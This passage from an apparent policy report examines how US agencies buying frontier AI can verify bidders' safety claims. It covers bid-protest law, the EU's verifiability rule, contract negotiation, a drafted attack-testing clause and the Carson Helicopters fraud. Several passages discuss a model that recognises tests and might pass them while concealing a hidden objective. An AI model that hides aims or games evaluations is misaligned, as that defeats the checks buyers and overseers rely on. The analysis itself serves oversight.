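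### Accusing the winner of lying

A rival can also allege material misrepresentation. Under the test GAO applied in the Veros case, a bidder may not knowingly misrepresent a fact to win a contract. The misrepresentation is material if the agency relied on it and it probably affected the evaluation significantly. If the rival proves all this, the winner can be disqualified, even if the agency had no way of knowing the truth. GAO has said such an award cannot stand because both the false statement and the agency's reliance on it damage the integrity of the process.

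It is difficult to prove that a bidder never meant to do what it proposed. In its proposal to the VA, the winner in the Veros case gave two leadership roles to employees of its subcontractor. It later told the Small Business Administration, which was deciding whether the company counted as small, that the subcontractor would supply only tools and data. GAO found the two accounts hard to reconcile but rejected the allegation, because nothing showed that the company had meant to do something different when it submitted its proposal. If the company later fails to do what it proposed, GAO treats that as contract administration, which it leaves to the agency. Rivals therefore have little basis for a protest if a developer promises monthly safety tests and drops them after the award.

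Vague claims are even less risky for a bidder. In GAO's *Harris Corporation; PRC Inc* (1992), the winner had said that "many" of the current contractor's employees had approached it about jobs. The contractor thought the number was two, and the winner said it was at least eight. GAO did not need to decide who was right, because the Air Force had given the claim little attention. A claim of "industry-leading safety" would probably be treated the same way. As the Veros case shows, a bidder has to be specific to get credit, but a rival can try to disprove a specific claim.

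A bidder's sincere belief in its claims may not be a complete defence. PubKGroup describes a Coast Guard competition in which the winner submitted résumés of the current contractor's staff, and evaluators gave it several strengths because of them. The winner believed it could hire these people, but GAO upheld the protest, saying that the company had a duty to make sure its proposal was accurate. This seems to conflict with the requirement that a misrepresentation be knowing. The two may be compatible because a company can find out whether it has the staff it claims, just as a developer can find out whether it ran the safety tests it describes.

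The protester also needs evidence. GAO rejected one claim about a subcontractor's availability because it rested on second-hand hearsay, at least some of it from an unnamed source (PubKGroup, *Protester Said Awardee Made a Misrepresentation*). It would probably also reject a rumour from a developer's former employee. But AI companies can often buy access to a competitor's model and test it themselves. They would generally have to protest within 10 days of when they knew or should have known the grounds. The winner could also reply that the agency is getting a different version of the model.

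Agencies can also act on their own findings. In *NetCentrics Corporation v. USA* (Kaplan, 2019), a Defense Department office investigated a rival's protest and concluded that the winner's final proposal revision contained material misrepresentations about staffing. The office rescinded the award and disqualified the company.

### When an agency can insist on a certificate

An agency that doesn't want to judge claims itself can require a certificate, but a company without one may protest that this restricts competition too much. The agency then has to show that the requirement is reasonably necessary to meet its needs.

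GAO's *Insight Technology Solutions, Inc* (2022) treats whether an agency can require a certificate separately from when it can require it. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wanted a contractor to run a call centre for its student visa programme. Late in the competition, it raised the required process-management certificate from level 1 to level 3. Of the 38 firms that had expressed interest, 14 said they were certified at level 3. GAO accepted the higher level because the work kept changing and the contractor would have to recommend improvements. But ICE also wanted the certificate when proposals were due, and GAO found no reason for a bidder to need it before the work started. ICE argued that an early certificate gave it an objective measure of quality. GAO replied that a pass/fail check could wait until just before the award.

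Agencies can require some certificates and data with proposals, before the award. In *KPaul Properties, LLC* (2021), GAO let the Department of Homeland Security require a certificate with the first-phase proposal because the certificate was meant to protect the supply chain for computer equipment, and bidders might have bought some of that equipment before the award. GAO has also let the Navy require airworthiness data with proposals because its evaluators needed to study the data to make sure people would be safe.

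A gate at AAL-1, the lowest level of outside audit, would probably pass the first test if the agency can explain why its own testing can't replace the audit. PubKGroup reports that the Navy lost a protest after it failed to explain why it treated manufacturing certificates as better evidence of timely delivery than a record of successful manufacturing. If the audit is only a gate, *Insight* suggests that a newcomer like Cedar, the unaudited bidder in the earlier example, should have until the award to get one. If evaluators need to read the audit to score it, the agency has a stronger case for asking for it with the proposal, as with the airworthiness data. A bidder that misses the deadline would then lose points but stay in the competition.

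An agency that sets a deadline for certification must enforce it. The Air Force required bidders to offer portable satellite terminals that were already certified when they submitted proposals. ATP Gov offered a certified terminal for $300 million. The winner offered a certified base model for $180 million, but adding a required tracking feature meant the terminal had to be certified again. The Air Force let the winner do this after the award. GAO upheld ATP's protest because the winner's terminal was not fully certified.

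AI developers modify their products much more often than satellite terminal makers do. If an agency requires an audit of "the model offered" and a bidder fine-tunes an audited model for benefits work, a rival could argue that nobody has audited the fine-tuned version. The agency should therefore specify in the RFP which changes require a new audit.

Agencies may sometimes waive a requirement. Fox Rothschild's *No Harm, No Foul* (2026) explains that a protester must show that the waiver harmed it, for example because it would have submitted a different proposal had it known. ATP could show this, since it would have offered a more capable terminal if certification could have come later. The protest still did not win ATP the contract. GAO can only recommend a remedy, and the Air Force refused to reopen the competition, citing cost, delay and national security.

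### The European rule

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on unverifiable claims in *EVN and Wienstrom* (case C-448/01) in December 2003. Austria was buying electricity for federal offices in Carinthia. Price counted for 55% of the score and renewable energy for 45%, but suppliers did not have to prove where their electricity came from. The court accepted the 45% weighting but held that a buyer breaches equal treatment if it sets a criterion that it neither intends to verify nor can verify. It also objected to giving bidders points for renewable electricity beyond what the offices would use. If a criterion turns out to be unlawful in this way, the buyer has to cancel the competition.

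The court's reasoning partly overlaps with the sceptics' case against scoring, but the court treats the advantage gained by exaggerating as unfair to honest bidders as well as bad for the buyer.

Article 67 of Directive 2014/24/EU, the EU's main law on public contracts, requires buyers to include specifications with their award criteria so that they can effectively verify the information bidders provide. If in doubt, buyers must check that information and any proof submitted with it. Article 44 lets them ask for a test report or certificate from an accredited body as proof that a bid meets an award criterion. If a bidder could not get the certificate in time through no fault of its own, the buyer must accept other suitable proof. This would help a developer that couldn't find an auditor.

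The European Commission included a revision of the procurement directives in its plans for 2026. Article 67 continues to apply until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt a replacement and it takes effect.

Under the American rule on face value, GAO asks whether the evaluators had reason to doubt a particular bidder. A buyer can break the European rule on verification before anyone has submitted a bid, because the European court asks whether the buyer had any means of checking bidders at all.

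### "The model has no hidden objectives"

Suppose the benefits agency makes this sentence an evaluation factor worth 20 points, and every bidder says its model qualifies. Under American law, the evaluators could probably give everyone all 20 points, but the factor would then not help them choose among the bidders.

The agency is more likely to get into trouble if it gives bidders different scores. Suppose Alder, the bidder with the deepest audit, submits 60 pages of outside tests and admits that its model seemed to recognise many of them, while Birch submits one confident paragraph. An evaluator who gave Birch more points because its paragraph raised no concerns would have trouble explaining that reasonably in writing. A higher score for Alder based on its evidence would probably survive a protest from Birch, provided the RFP said that evidence would count.

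Alder's admission probably isn't significant contrary evidence of the kind in *Carson*, because a model can recognise tests without hiding anything. Recognising tests makes the results less informative, which is a good reason to award fewer points but not to treat the promise as broken. An auditor's finding that the model had concealed an aim would be different. Alder would have almost no chance of proving that Birch had lied, since it would have to show that Birch knew about an aim that Birch's own staff may have had no way to detect.

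In Austria, a losing bidder could challenge the criterion itself. No test available today would let the agency verify the claim effectively, so a court that followed *EVN* would probably find the criterion unlawful, however carefully the evaluators had applied it. The agency could cite existing tests, but a model that detected them could pass despite having a hidden objective.

A different wording might work in both systems. The agency could award the 20 points for the results of specified tests for concealed aims, run by an outside auditor whose full report it can read. It could then check that the tests took place, that they covered the version on offer and that the auditor reported them accurately. Electricity buyers, who can't tell wind power from coal power at the socket, similarly rely on certificates that record how it was generated. Those certificates at least show that somebody generated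 the renewable power. The auditor's report would show only that certain tests had found no hidden aim, and the agency should name the factor accordingly.

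## Whether negotiation makes safety claims more reliable

An agency that doubts a safety claim can mark it down, but it can also use negotiations to tell the bidder what is missing and ask for a binding commitment. The bidder's final proposal revision may then contain a claim the agency can enforce, better evidence for the claim, or only the same claim with better wording. The result depends a lot on what the contracting officer asks for, and for most of the past sixty years officers have asked for very little.

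### How "discussions" became a list of weaknesses

In 1947 Congress told the armed services to buy by sealed bid unless special circumstances justified negotiation. The Korean War emergency qualified, and President Eisenhower did not cancel the emergency after the 1953 truce. *Competitive Negotiation Under The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (Edwards, 2026) recounts that Congress then discovered the Defense Department was negotiating more than 90% of its contract spending. Senator Paul Douglas complained in 1957 that the department and its three services had four different views of what "negotiation" meant.

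The department hoped to prevent a new law, so in 1961 it amended its rules to require "written or oral discussions" with every responsible bidder in the competitive range. Congress enacted the requirement anyway in 1962 because it wanted agencies to bargain for better prices.

Losing bidders then began to protest about how agencies conducted these discussions. GAO has addressed the subject in at least 2,371 decisions, and it required discussions to be meaningful, fair and equal. By 1984 the FAR also prohibited "technical levelling" (coaching a weak bidder up to the standard of the others over several rounds) and "technical transfusion" (passing one bidder's ideas to another). An officer could therefore lose a protest by saying either too little or too much, and many told bidders only what was wrong. Edwards, a former Air Force and Energy Department contracting official, was taught as an intern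 in 1975 to tell a bidder what was wrong with its proposal, "but not how to fix it". Some officers just read their comments aloud from a memorandum.

A 1997 rewrite dropped the ban on levelling and encouraged officers to suggest other improvements, though they still could not reveal one bidder's technical solution to another. Few officers used their new freedom to bargain openly.

### What the officer must do now

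The overhauled section 15.204-2 replaces "discussions" with "negotiations". The officer must still negotiate with every responsible bidder in the competitive range, but need only "indicate to, or negotiate with" each one any deficiencies or significant weaknesses. The officer may then negotiate further with one bidder and not the others, and may drop a bidder at any time after concluding that it is unlikely to win. The bidders still in the range then get equal time for a final revision.

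George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* wrongly lists "no required discussions with all in competitive range" among the changes. Both the new text and the statutes behind it require negotiating with everyone in the range. Edwards and Nash (2026), in *FAR Part 15 Is (Almost) Overhauled*, suggest abolishing this requirement but acknowledge that only Congress could do so. SmallGovCon's *FAR 2.0 Update* states the rule correctly and adds that the freedom to treat bidders differently in later rounds may weaken protests about unequal discussions.

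This freedom could help the buyer check safety claims. The benefits agency might spend an afternoon with Alder, whose outside auditor has already examined its safeguards, and a week with Birch, whose auditor accepted most of the company's claims without checking them.

It is less clear whether the officer now has to bargain. In an official briefing that Edwards quotes, two members of the overhaul staff said the goal was "actual bargaining on material elements of a proposal". But the regulation does not define negotiation, and neither GAO nor the Court of Federal Claims has ever held that an officer must make offers and counteroffers. The words "indicate to, or" also seem to let officers continue much as before. An officer could perhaps comply by sending Birch a short notice that its safety plan has a significant weakness, but that would not make Birch's claims more reliable.

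Bargaining can also reduce safety. If the RFP gives credit for exceeding a minimum, the officer may ask a bidder for more, but may also suggest that it remove the excess and cut its price. For example, if a developer offers weekly safety tests and the RFP requires only quarterly ones, the officer might say the bid would be more competitive with fewer tests and a lower price.

### Promises and essays

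Whether or not an officer bargains, the talks can bind a bidder only to what ends up in the contract. Edwards distinguishes the promises in a proposal, which make up the offer, from the information that comes with them, but agencies often blur the two. He quotes an RFP that told bidders to describe the main risks of the work, the probability and impact of each, and their "proposed mitigation approach". Evaluators would rate the answers for "effectiveness, reasonableness, and efficiency". A bidder could not tell whether the agency wanted commitments or an essay. An agency that asked bidders to describe their approach to AI safety would create the same confusion.

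Suppose Birch attaches a safety report to its proposal that says, "We test every new model for biological misuse before release." Evaluators like this and rate the report "good". The officer awards Birch the contract but doesn't include the report in it. Nine months later, Birch releases a model it has not tested. The agency probably couldn't claim a breach, because the sentence described Birch's practice at the time and the contract contains no promise to continue it.

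Putting all 40 pages into the contract would only partly help, because the parties would have to argue about which sentences were promises and what Birch had promised by writing that it "takes a layered approach" to safeguards.

The overhaul staff seem comfortable with this. They said at the briefing that officers need no longer worry about deficiencies in descriptions that "aren't firm commitments", and that it is not a deficiency if a company describes a plan it might use and changes it after the award. That is sensible for a janitorial company's staffing plan, but a frontier developer's plan may be most of what the evaluators know about how the company will handle a dangerous model.

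Edwards and Ralph Nash, an emeritus law professor at George Washington University, propose a stricter separation. The agency would state in the RFP which parts of a proposal are promises, and the officer would negotiate only those. Edwards would treat the rest as a test of the bidder's understanding and ability. The agency would count this material in choosing a winner but would not disclose weaknesses in it or let bidders revise it. Nash, in an addendum, would let officers ask questions about this material and negotiate to turn a described approach into a promise.

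Nash's addition is more useful for safety. Edwards's version may also conflict with the regulation, which requires the officer to raise significant weaknesses "in the proposal" and makes no exception for essays. If evaluators record a significant weakness in a safety plan and the officer doesn't raise it, the bidder has obvious grounds for a protest.

### From a claim to a clause

Suppose that Birch, a bidder, claims that "our model resisted 98% of attacks in our own tests". The officer first has to find out what this means. Under the new rules, the officer can request supporting documents as a clarification, as long as the price and other material elements stay the same, according to the government's job aid, *Revolutionary Changes in FAR Part 15 Clarifications and Negotiations*. The officer may ask Birch alone, at any time before the award. Birch sends a report showing that its own staff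 wrote 500 attacks and tried them on an earlier version of the model.

The officer then asks Birch during negotiations to promise 98%. Birch refuses, because it does not know what attacks the agency has in mind and somebody can always invent a harder one. This is a fair objection, so they agree on five types of attack and on an outside tester who will keep the specific attacks secret.

Next they need a pass mark. The officer proposes that no more than 20 attacks in 1,000 may succeed. Birch points out that a model which really does resist 98% of attacks would fail that test about 44% of the time through bad luck. With a limit of 30, it would fail only about 1% of the time, while a model that resisted 95% would almost always fail. Even a 1% chance adds up to roughly one in five over twenty quarterly tests, so they also agree on a retest. The clause might read:

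> The Assistant must pass the Attack Test before acceptance, every three months afterwards, and before any new version enters use. The Tester will make 1,000 attacks that the Contractor has not seen, 200 of each type in Annex C. An attack succeeds if the Assistant reveals any part of another person's record. The Assistant passes if no more than 30 attacks succeed. If it fails, the Tester will repeat the test within 14 days using new attacks. If it fails again, the Agency may withhold 20% of the monthly fee until the Assistant passes and, after 60 days, may terminate for default.

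On a $40 million contract over five years, 20% of the monthly fee is about $133,000. In the earlier example, a developer could save $4 million per contract by neglecting safety work, or about $67,000 a month. Failing the test would therefore cost Birch more than it saved, even without the threat of termination. The clause works mainly by making detection likely, so it doesn't need the enormous penalties that would be necessary if detection were unlikely.

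The evaluators can also learn from how Birch reacts to the clause. If Birch believes its 98% figure, it should accept the clause for little more than the cost of the tests. If it asks for another $3 million or wants the limit raised to 100, that suggests it doubts the figure, which a longer safety report would not have revealed.

Before closing the talks, the officer should settle the wording with Birch. Edwards says officers traditionally sent bidders away after discussions to write revised proposals that contained "who knows what". Edwards and Nash recommend reaching a tentative agreement first, so that the final revision mostly confirms it. The officer must then put the clause in the contract itself.

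The agency should also have announced in the RFP that it would give credit for binding safety commitments above its minimum. If it instead wants something that departs from its stated requirements, the officer has to amend the RFP for all bidders, without revealing the idea of the bidder who suggested it. The other bidders can then revise their proposals. Edwards worries that this makes companies save their innovations until after the award. A developer with a clever way of proving its safeguards work might also hold it back until then.

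Negotiating a complex purchase takes time. Edwards and Nash think an officer should keep no more than three bidders in the competitive range, and that a session of an hour or two with each would probably be wasted. They also suspect that few officers have much experience negotiating complex terms. A frontier developer's lawyers probably have a lot, and they might get "reveals any part of another person's record" changed to "materially reveals" without the officer seeing why the change matters.

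Some claims can't go through this process. If Birch claims that its model has no hidden aims, the officer can ask for a warranty, but the two sides would have no equivalent of the Attack Test to write into it. They could instead agree that Birch will run specified tests for hidden aims on each new model and send the agency the full results within a week. The agency could enforce that promise, but the promise wouldn't guarantee that the model has no hidden aims.

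### A better-written section and the same model

The officer has to tell Birch about significant weaknesses even if doing so doesn't lead to a clause. Suppose the officer tells Birch that "the safety plan does not adequately explain how the company would detect misuse". Birch hires a consultant, who adds six pages on detecting misuse. The evaluators then raise the rating from "acceptable" to "good", even though the model and the people running it have not changed.

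The old ban on levelling addressed something close to this by prohibiting buyers from helping a bidder by pointing out weaknesses that came from its "lack of diligence, competence, or inventiveness". A first draft can be evidence of those qualities, and feedback destroys some of that evidence. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and that 80% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones write a good safety plan unaided. A good plan then raises the chance that its author is careful from 50% to 73%. If feedback enables 95% of careful developers and 90% of careless ones to write a good plan, a good plan raises that chance only to 51%.

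Feedback can also keep an agency from underrating a bidder. Cedar has the best test results of the three, but its proposal may be poorly written. If it has a competent incident team and forgot to mention it, the agency benefits from asking. A notice may even lead a company without an incident team to hire one to win the contract.

Evaluators can get these benefits without rewarding the consultant if they describe each weakness as missing evidence or a missing commitment. They should also warn bidders in the RFP that new wording alone will not improve a safety rating.

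| Weakness the officer raises | Revision that changes only the text | Revision that could earn a better rating |
|---|---|---|
| The misuse report covers an earlier version | A paragraph on how similar the two versions are | The same tests run on the version offered, with complete logs |
| The assistant disclosed applicants' records in the agency's tests | A page on the company's commitment to privacy | A changed configuration, and fewer failures in new tests |
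| Nothing shows that the company follows its release rules | A diagram of the release process | Dated test records for ten past releases that the agency picks |
| The incident plan has no response time | "We respond rapidly to all incidents" | A one-hour limit in the contract, with a deduction for missing it |

The agency has to be careful when it reruns its own tests. In the earlier tradeoff example, offer B failed seriously in 16 of 2,000 conversations. If the officer shows the bidder those 16, the bidder can fix them without fixing the underlying problem. The officer should describe the type of failure and keep the conversations secret, and the agency should write 2,000 new ones for the retest.

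If B's failures fall from 16 to 12, the improvement may be luck, because an unchanged assistant would do at least that much better about 29% of the time. A fall from 16 to 5 would happen by luck only about once in 75 attempts, so the evaluators could reasonably raise B's rating. The regulation doesn't require equal negotiations after the first round, but offering every remaining bidder a retest would be wise, because a rival might otherwise argue that B got two chances at the same test.

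Retesting three bidders would take another 300 hours of grading. An agency without the time for this could retest only bidders that have changed something. It could also drop any bidder that answers a request for evidence with more prose, which the new text allows if the officer concludes that the bidder is unlikely to win.

### If the model changes before the final revision

The bidder may also change its model for reasons unrelated to the negotiations. Suppose the agency tests Birch's version 4.1 in April, negotiates in May and sets 30 June as the deadline for final revisions. On 10 June Birch releases version 4.2. If each of three bidders releases a new model every ten months, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one will do so during a given three-month gap.

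Birch wants to offer 4.2 and keep the rating that 4.1 earned. The agency should not allow this, because it would be rating one model on another's results, and a rival could protest much as ATP did over the modified satellite terminal. Requiring Birch to stay with 4.1 also has drawbacks, since Birch may plan to retire it by autumn and 4.2 may fix a security flaw.

The RFP could deal with this by setting a date, perhaps three weeks before final revisions are due, by which each bidder must identify exactly what it is offering. The bidder should list the system's standing instructions, safety filters and tools as well as the model, because changing any of them can alter the results. The agency would then rerun its tests on whatever had changed. Four caseworkers could grade one bidder's 2,000 conversations in about 25 hours each, so three weeks is tight but feasible. If the agency extends the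 deadline, it has to give every bidder the same amount of time.

Birch could still switch to 4.2 after that date, because the regulation entitles it to submit a revision. But the agency could state in the RFP that it will treat an untested version as having no test results. Most bidders would then stay with the version the agency had tested. An exception for urgent security fixes would be sensible if the bidder discloses the flaw and the agency can at least repeat the tests most likely to reveal side effects.

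After final revisions, a bidder can't substitute a new model by calling it a clarification, so the officer would have to reopen negotiations to accept one. The regulation seems to allow this, because it requires only a notice that the government "intends" to make its award without further revisions. But by the time the agency had tested 4.2, Alder might have a new model too. The agency would usually do better to award the contract on the versions it has tested and rely on a clause like the Attack Test, which would let Birch introduce 4.2 as soon as that model passed.

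## What happened when buyers relied on unchecked claims

Federal buyers have relied on bidders' unchecked claims about firefighting helicopters and about computer security, with poor results. The helicopter claims would have been easy to check, because anyone with the right scales can weigh a helicopter. Checking a company's computer security requires an expert to examine its network and records, and an agency buying frontier AI faces a problem closer to this one.

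### The bids from Carson Helicopters

In 2008 the US Forest Service invited bids for several contracts to fly water and firefighters to wildfires. The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Crash During Takeoff of Carson Helicopters, Inc., Firefighting Helicopter* (2010), describes how the Forest Service evaluated the bids. On the main contracts, a large helicopter of the type Carson offered had to be able to hover at 7,000 feet and 20°C with a load of 3,000 pounds. Evaluators also calculated the cost per pound delivered, so if two helicopters had the same price, the one that could lift more was better value. Exaggerating payload could therefore help a bidder meet the minimum requirement and also make its bid look like better value.

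Payload depends on the helicopter's own weight and engine power. The Forest Service required bidders to have weighed each helicopter within the previous two years and to use performance charts approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but it did not weigh the helicopters itself.

Carson Helicopters offered up to ten Sikorsky S-61s in each of four bids. Two of the helicopters were in pieces in Pennsylvania, and nobody had weighed them. According to the indictment, U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Steven Metheny and Levi Phillips* (2013), Carson's maintenance director, Phillips, faked their weights with a spreadsheet. Metheny, a vice president, could enter the weight he wanted, and a formula would produce a plausible scale reading for each wheel. The two men then adjusted the left and right readings so they would not be identical. Carson's bids also included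 a record stating that Metheny had witnessed the weighing of a helicopter that was in another country at the time.

The indictment also accuses Metheny of submitting a false performance chart. A genuine chart for the S-61 showed how much power an engine could produce for two and a half minutes in an emergency. In 2006 the Forest Service had told operators not to use that chart in bids, and Carson had formally objected. Carson's 2008 bids contained the emergency chart under the heading of the ordinary take-off chart. A year earlier, Carson had won its protest against Croman by showing that Croman had used the wrong chart.

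In April 2008, Forest Service evaluators noticed that Carson was claiming much higher payloads than other companies flying the same model, and they asked why. Metheny replied that Carson had upgraded its helicopters and had new charts that its competitors could not use. He sent the false chart again. The evaluators accepted it as an answer, and the Forest Service awarded Carson the first contract eight days later.

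Carson's paperwork contained other clues. The weight records gave readings to a tenth of a pound, although the scales displayed only whole pounds. On eight helicopters, the left and right readings differed by exactly 80 pounds. One helicopter's weight record listed a 1,090-pound water tank as already installed in January, but its maintenance log showed that mechanics installed it in March. A Forest Service inspector examined that helicopter in June, but the agency's procedures did not require him to compare the two documents.

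### The crash and its causes

That helicopter crashed on 5 August 2008. It had won its contract mainly as a water carrier, but the Forest Service then wanted it to carry firefighters as well. Officials phoned Carson's vice president, who said he saw no problem. (An agency that bought an AI assistant to draft letters and then let it change applicants' records would be making a similar change, and should test it again first.)

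The helicopter was picking up its third group of firefighters from a clearing at about 6,000 feet near Weaverville, California. Soon after take-off, it hit trees, fell and burned. Nine people died: the pilot, a Forest Service inspector evaluating the pilot, and seven firefighters. The co-pilot and three other firefighters survived with serious injuries.

That morning the pilot had calculated that the helicopter could carry 2,552 pounds of people and cargo at 6,000 feet and 32°C. The NTSB repeated the calculation, correcting one error at a time.

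| Calculation | Allowable payload |
|---|---|
| The pilot's figure | 2,552 pounds |
| Without counting engine power above the guaranteed minimum | 1,792 pounds |
| Also using the correct chart | 592 pounds |
| Also using NTSB's estimate of the helicopter's weight | −845 pounds |

Under the Forest Service's rules, the helicopter was too heavy for those conditions before any firefighters boarded. Cooler weather helped by the time of the crash, but the helicopter still weighed about 19,000 pounds, and the rules would have allowed 17,000.

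The NTSB listed these actions by Carson as probable causes: intentionally understating the helicopter's weight, altering the chart, and counting the extra engine power. It also blamed insufficient oversight by the Forest Service and the FAA. The NTSB said the crew contributed by not addressing how close the helicopter had been to its limit on the two previous take-offs.

The two agencies had partly relied on each other. The Forest Service required companies carrying passengers to hold an FAA certificate, and the NTSB thought this might explain why the Forest Service checked so little itself. The FAA regarded flights under Forest Service contracts as mostly outside its responsibility. After the crash, two pilots wrote to the local FAA office about wrong weights. Its inspectors concluded that the errors seemed inadvertent, and one wrote that "it is not the FAA's concern about what another agency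 allows" in its bidding. An agency that relies on another body's approval of an AI developer should find out what that body checked.

The crash did not immediately expose the fraud. Nine days later, according to the indictment, Metheny offered a replacement helicopter with more false documents, and the Forest Service accepted it. On 22 August the agency awarded Carson another contract, covering nine more S-61s. It weighed ten of Carson's helicopters between 25 September and 2 October. Seven were heavier than Carson had stated in its bids, and five could not meet the minimum payload.

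Metheny and Phillips had tried to get crews to remove equipment before the weighing, according to *Former Carson Helicopter Vice President Sentenced to Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon. Some refused, and one crew chief said he was done lying about the weight. The Forest Service terminated the main contracts in February 2009.

### The dispute over the cause

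Carson and the surviving co-pilot, William Coultas, rejected the NTSB's account of the crash. Wildfire Today's *Carson continues to question NTSB's findings of cause of fatal helicopter crash* reports that Carson blamed a clogged fuel control unit for a loss of engine power and blamed a single manager for the false weights. Coultas said the NTSB had ignored his testimony, and he and the pilot's family accused investigators of losing engine parts that would have supported it.

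The NTSB considered engine failure, but concluded from the sound on the cockpit recording that both engines were running normally at maximum speed. The traces of contamination it found in the fuel control units were too small to affect them.

A jury in Oregon nevertheless found against General Electric, which had made the engines. AIN's *Jurors Fault GE in Iron 44 Crash* (2012) puts the award to Coultas, his wife and the pilot's widow at $69.7 million. The jury put 57% of the responsibility on General Electric, which planned to appeal and said the verdict contradicted NTSB's findings, according to Flying's *GE Culpable in 2008 Sikorsky Crash, Jury Says*. Federal law bars NTSB's reports as evidence in such lawsuits, so the jury was not reviewing the agency's report.

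The two sides may never agree on whether an engine failed, but that matters less for procurement than it does for the families, because Carson had won contracts with false weights either way. The NTSB found that the crashed helicopter and five others would not have met the payload requirement at their true weights. Coultas himself said he would never have used the charts if he had known they were false.

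### Seven years from bid to sentence

A grand jury indicted Phillips and Metheny in February 2013. Phillips pleaded guilty that September. Metheny pleaded guilty in November 2014 to making a false statement and to conspiracy. In June 2015 a judge sentenced Metheny to 151 months in prison, according to AIN's *Former Carson Helicopters V-P Sentenced to Prison* (2015). Phillips got 25 months. The same judge who sentenced Metheny granted him early release in 2021, after about six years, partly because of his health, Wildfire Today reports.

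The contracts were worth more than $51 million. The US Attorney's Office says Carson received nearly $19 million before the Forest Service cancelled them, although the payments listed in the indictment add up to about $22.8 million.

A prison sentence of more than twelve years ought to deter most executives from exaggerating in a bid, but only if they think somebody might detect it. The criminal investigation of Carson began when NTSB briefed government investigators about the crash, according to the Transportation Department inspector general's *Former Carson Helicopter Services Vice President Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*. Nobody can say how long the fraud would have lasted without that briefing.

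The case shows how strong the incentive to overstate can be, and what harm can follow when a buyer does not check. Weight claims can be checked, and the Forest Service now has its own inspectors watch each winning bidder's aircraft being weighed, before or after the award. An agency buying an AI assistant can similarly run its own tests on the version offered, but no test measures dangerous capabilities or hidden aims as reliably as a scale measures weight.

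### Contractors that score their own security

Defence contractors often keep sensitive but unclassified government information on their own computers. A standard called NIST SP 800-171 lists 110 requirements for protecting it, such as controlling who can log in and keeping records of what they do. A contractor scores itself by starting at 110 and subtracting one, three or five points for most requirements it does not meet, so the score can fall as low as −203.

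*Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (Federal Register, 2024) says that the Defense Department had relied on bidders' own statements that they met the cybersecurity standard, and that government assessors had verified compliance only "in some instances". In 2019, the department's inspector general audited a small group of contractors and concluded that they were not consistently meeting the requirements.

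An individual company's score can be very wrong. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was really −142, which is 246 points lower on a scale that spans 313. MORSECORP is an extreme example that became public through a lawsuit, so it is weak evidence of how accurate scores are on average.

Many contractors admit to gaps. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors in which the average score was 51, up from 33 the year before. A company that scores 51 is admitting that it misses roughly a dozen requirements or more. One likely reason for this candour is that, for years, the department generally required contractors to have a recent score on file but set no minimum, so an honest low score did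 them little harm. AI developers would probably be less candid if an agency rated them on scores they had given themselves, because each lost point could lose them the contract.

The same survey found that only 65% of contractors were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate, down from 89% in 2025 and 94% in 2024. The researchers asked them in May 2026, six months before many expected to face outside assessors. Preparing for an assessment may have shown some companies that they had scored themselves too high. CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, helps contractors comply with the standard, so it benefits when they doubt their scores.

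### Outside certification, and its suspension

The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme in 2019 to make these claims more reliable. Contractors assess themselves at level 1 of the programme's three levels. At level 2, which covers the 110 requirements, some contractors may assess themselves and others need a certificate from an accredited private assessor. Government assessors check contractors at level 3, which adds requirements for the most sensitive work.

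According to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026), CMMC self-assessment requirements took effect in November 2025. Private assessments were due to become mandatory for level 2 contracts in November 2026, and government assessments for level 3 contracts a year later. The programme was to cover all contracts by November 2028.

On 13 July 2026 the Defense Department, which now also uses the name Department of War, suspended every phase of its CMMC cybersecurity requirements after the first. Its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026), keeps the self-assessment requirements in place. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department cited prohibitive costs and a shortage of assessors. Officials feared that companies would stop selling to the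 military. *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (SC Media, 2026) reports an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion.

For now, contracting officers cannot require the outside certificates. They must remove the requirement from open solicitations, and from existing contracts by the time they exercise the next option or make the next routine change, according to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*. A task force reviewing the programme had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

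Seven years after the programme began, the department still relies mainly on contractors' own scores. The suspension is evidence that outside certification is expensive and hard to staff, but not that it fails to find problems. Contractors do not object to rules in general, since 90% of those in the CyberSheath survey favoured legally required minimum standards.

CMMC would have required assessments of tens of thousands of companies, many of them small manufacturers. By contrast, only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and most of them could easily afford an audit. But AI auditors have no settled list of requirements like the 110 that computer security assessors check. If the Defense Department could not find enough people to check that list, an agency should not assume it can quickly find enough people to audit AI developers.

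### A signature in place of an inspection

The government also tried asking software companies to vouch for themselves. In September 2022 OMB told agencies to use only software whose producer attested to following secure development practices. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, published a standard form in March 2024. The company's chief executive or an authorised representative signed it to confirm practices such as protecting its programmers' systems and checking code for known weaknesses. A company could have an outside assessor confirm its compliance, but most needed only the signature.

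In January 2025 President Biden ordered a stricter version. Companies would have had to send CISA evidence for their attestations, and CISA would have checked a sample. President Trump cancelled that plan in June 2025. In January 2026 OMB also withdrew the original requirement, arguing that it had put compliance paperwork ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still ask for the form if they think it useful.

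The form was in use for less than two years, so it is hard to tell whether it made any software safer. OMB's criticism is plausible, because a careless company could sign the form as easily as a careful one. The stricter version might have fixed this problem, but the government dropped it before trying it.

AI developers' claims about their own practices, such as testing every model before release, resemble these attestations. A signed claim can still be false, but the government then has a specific statement and a named person to pursue.

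### False Claims Act settlements

The False Claims Act is the main civil law for pursuing such statements. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A private person who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered, usually 15% to 30%.

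The Justice Department has used the law against contractors accused of misstating their computer security. Three settlements with such contractors each began with a whistleblower's lawsuit.

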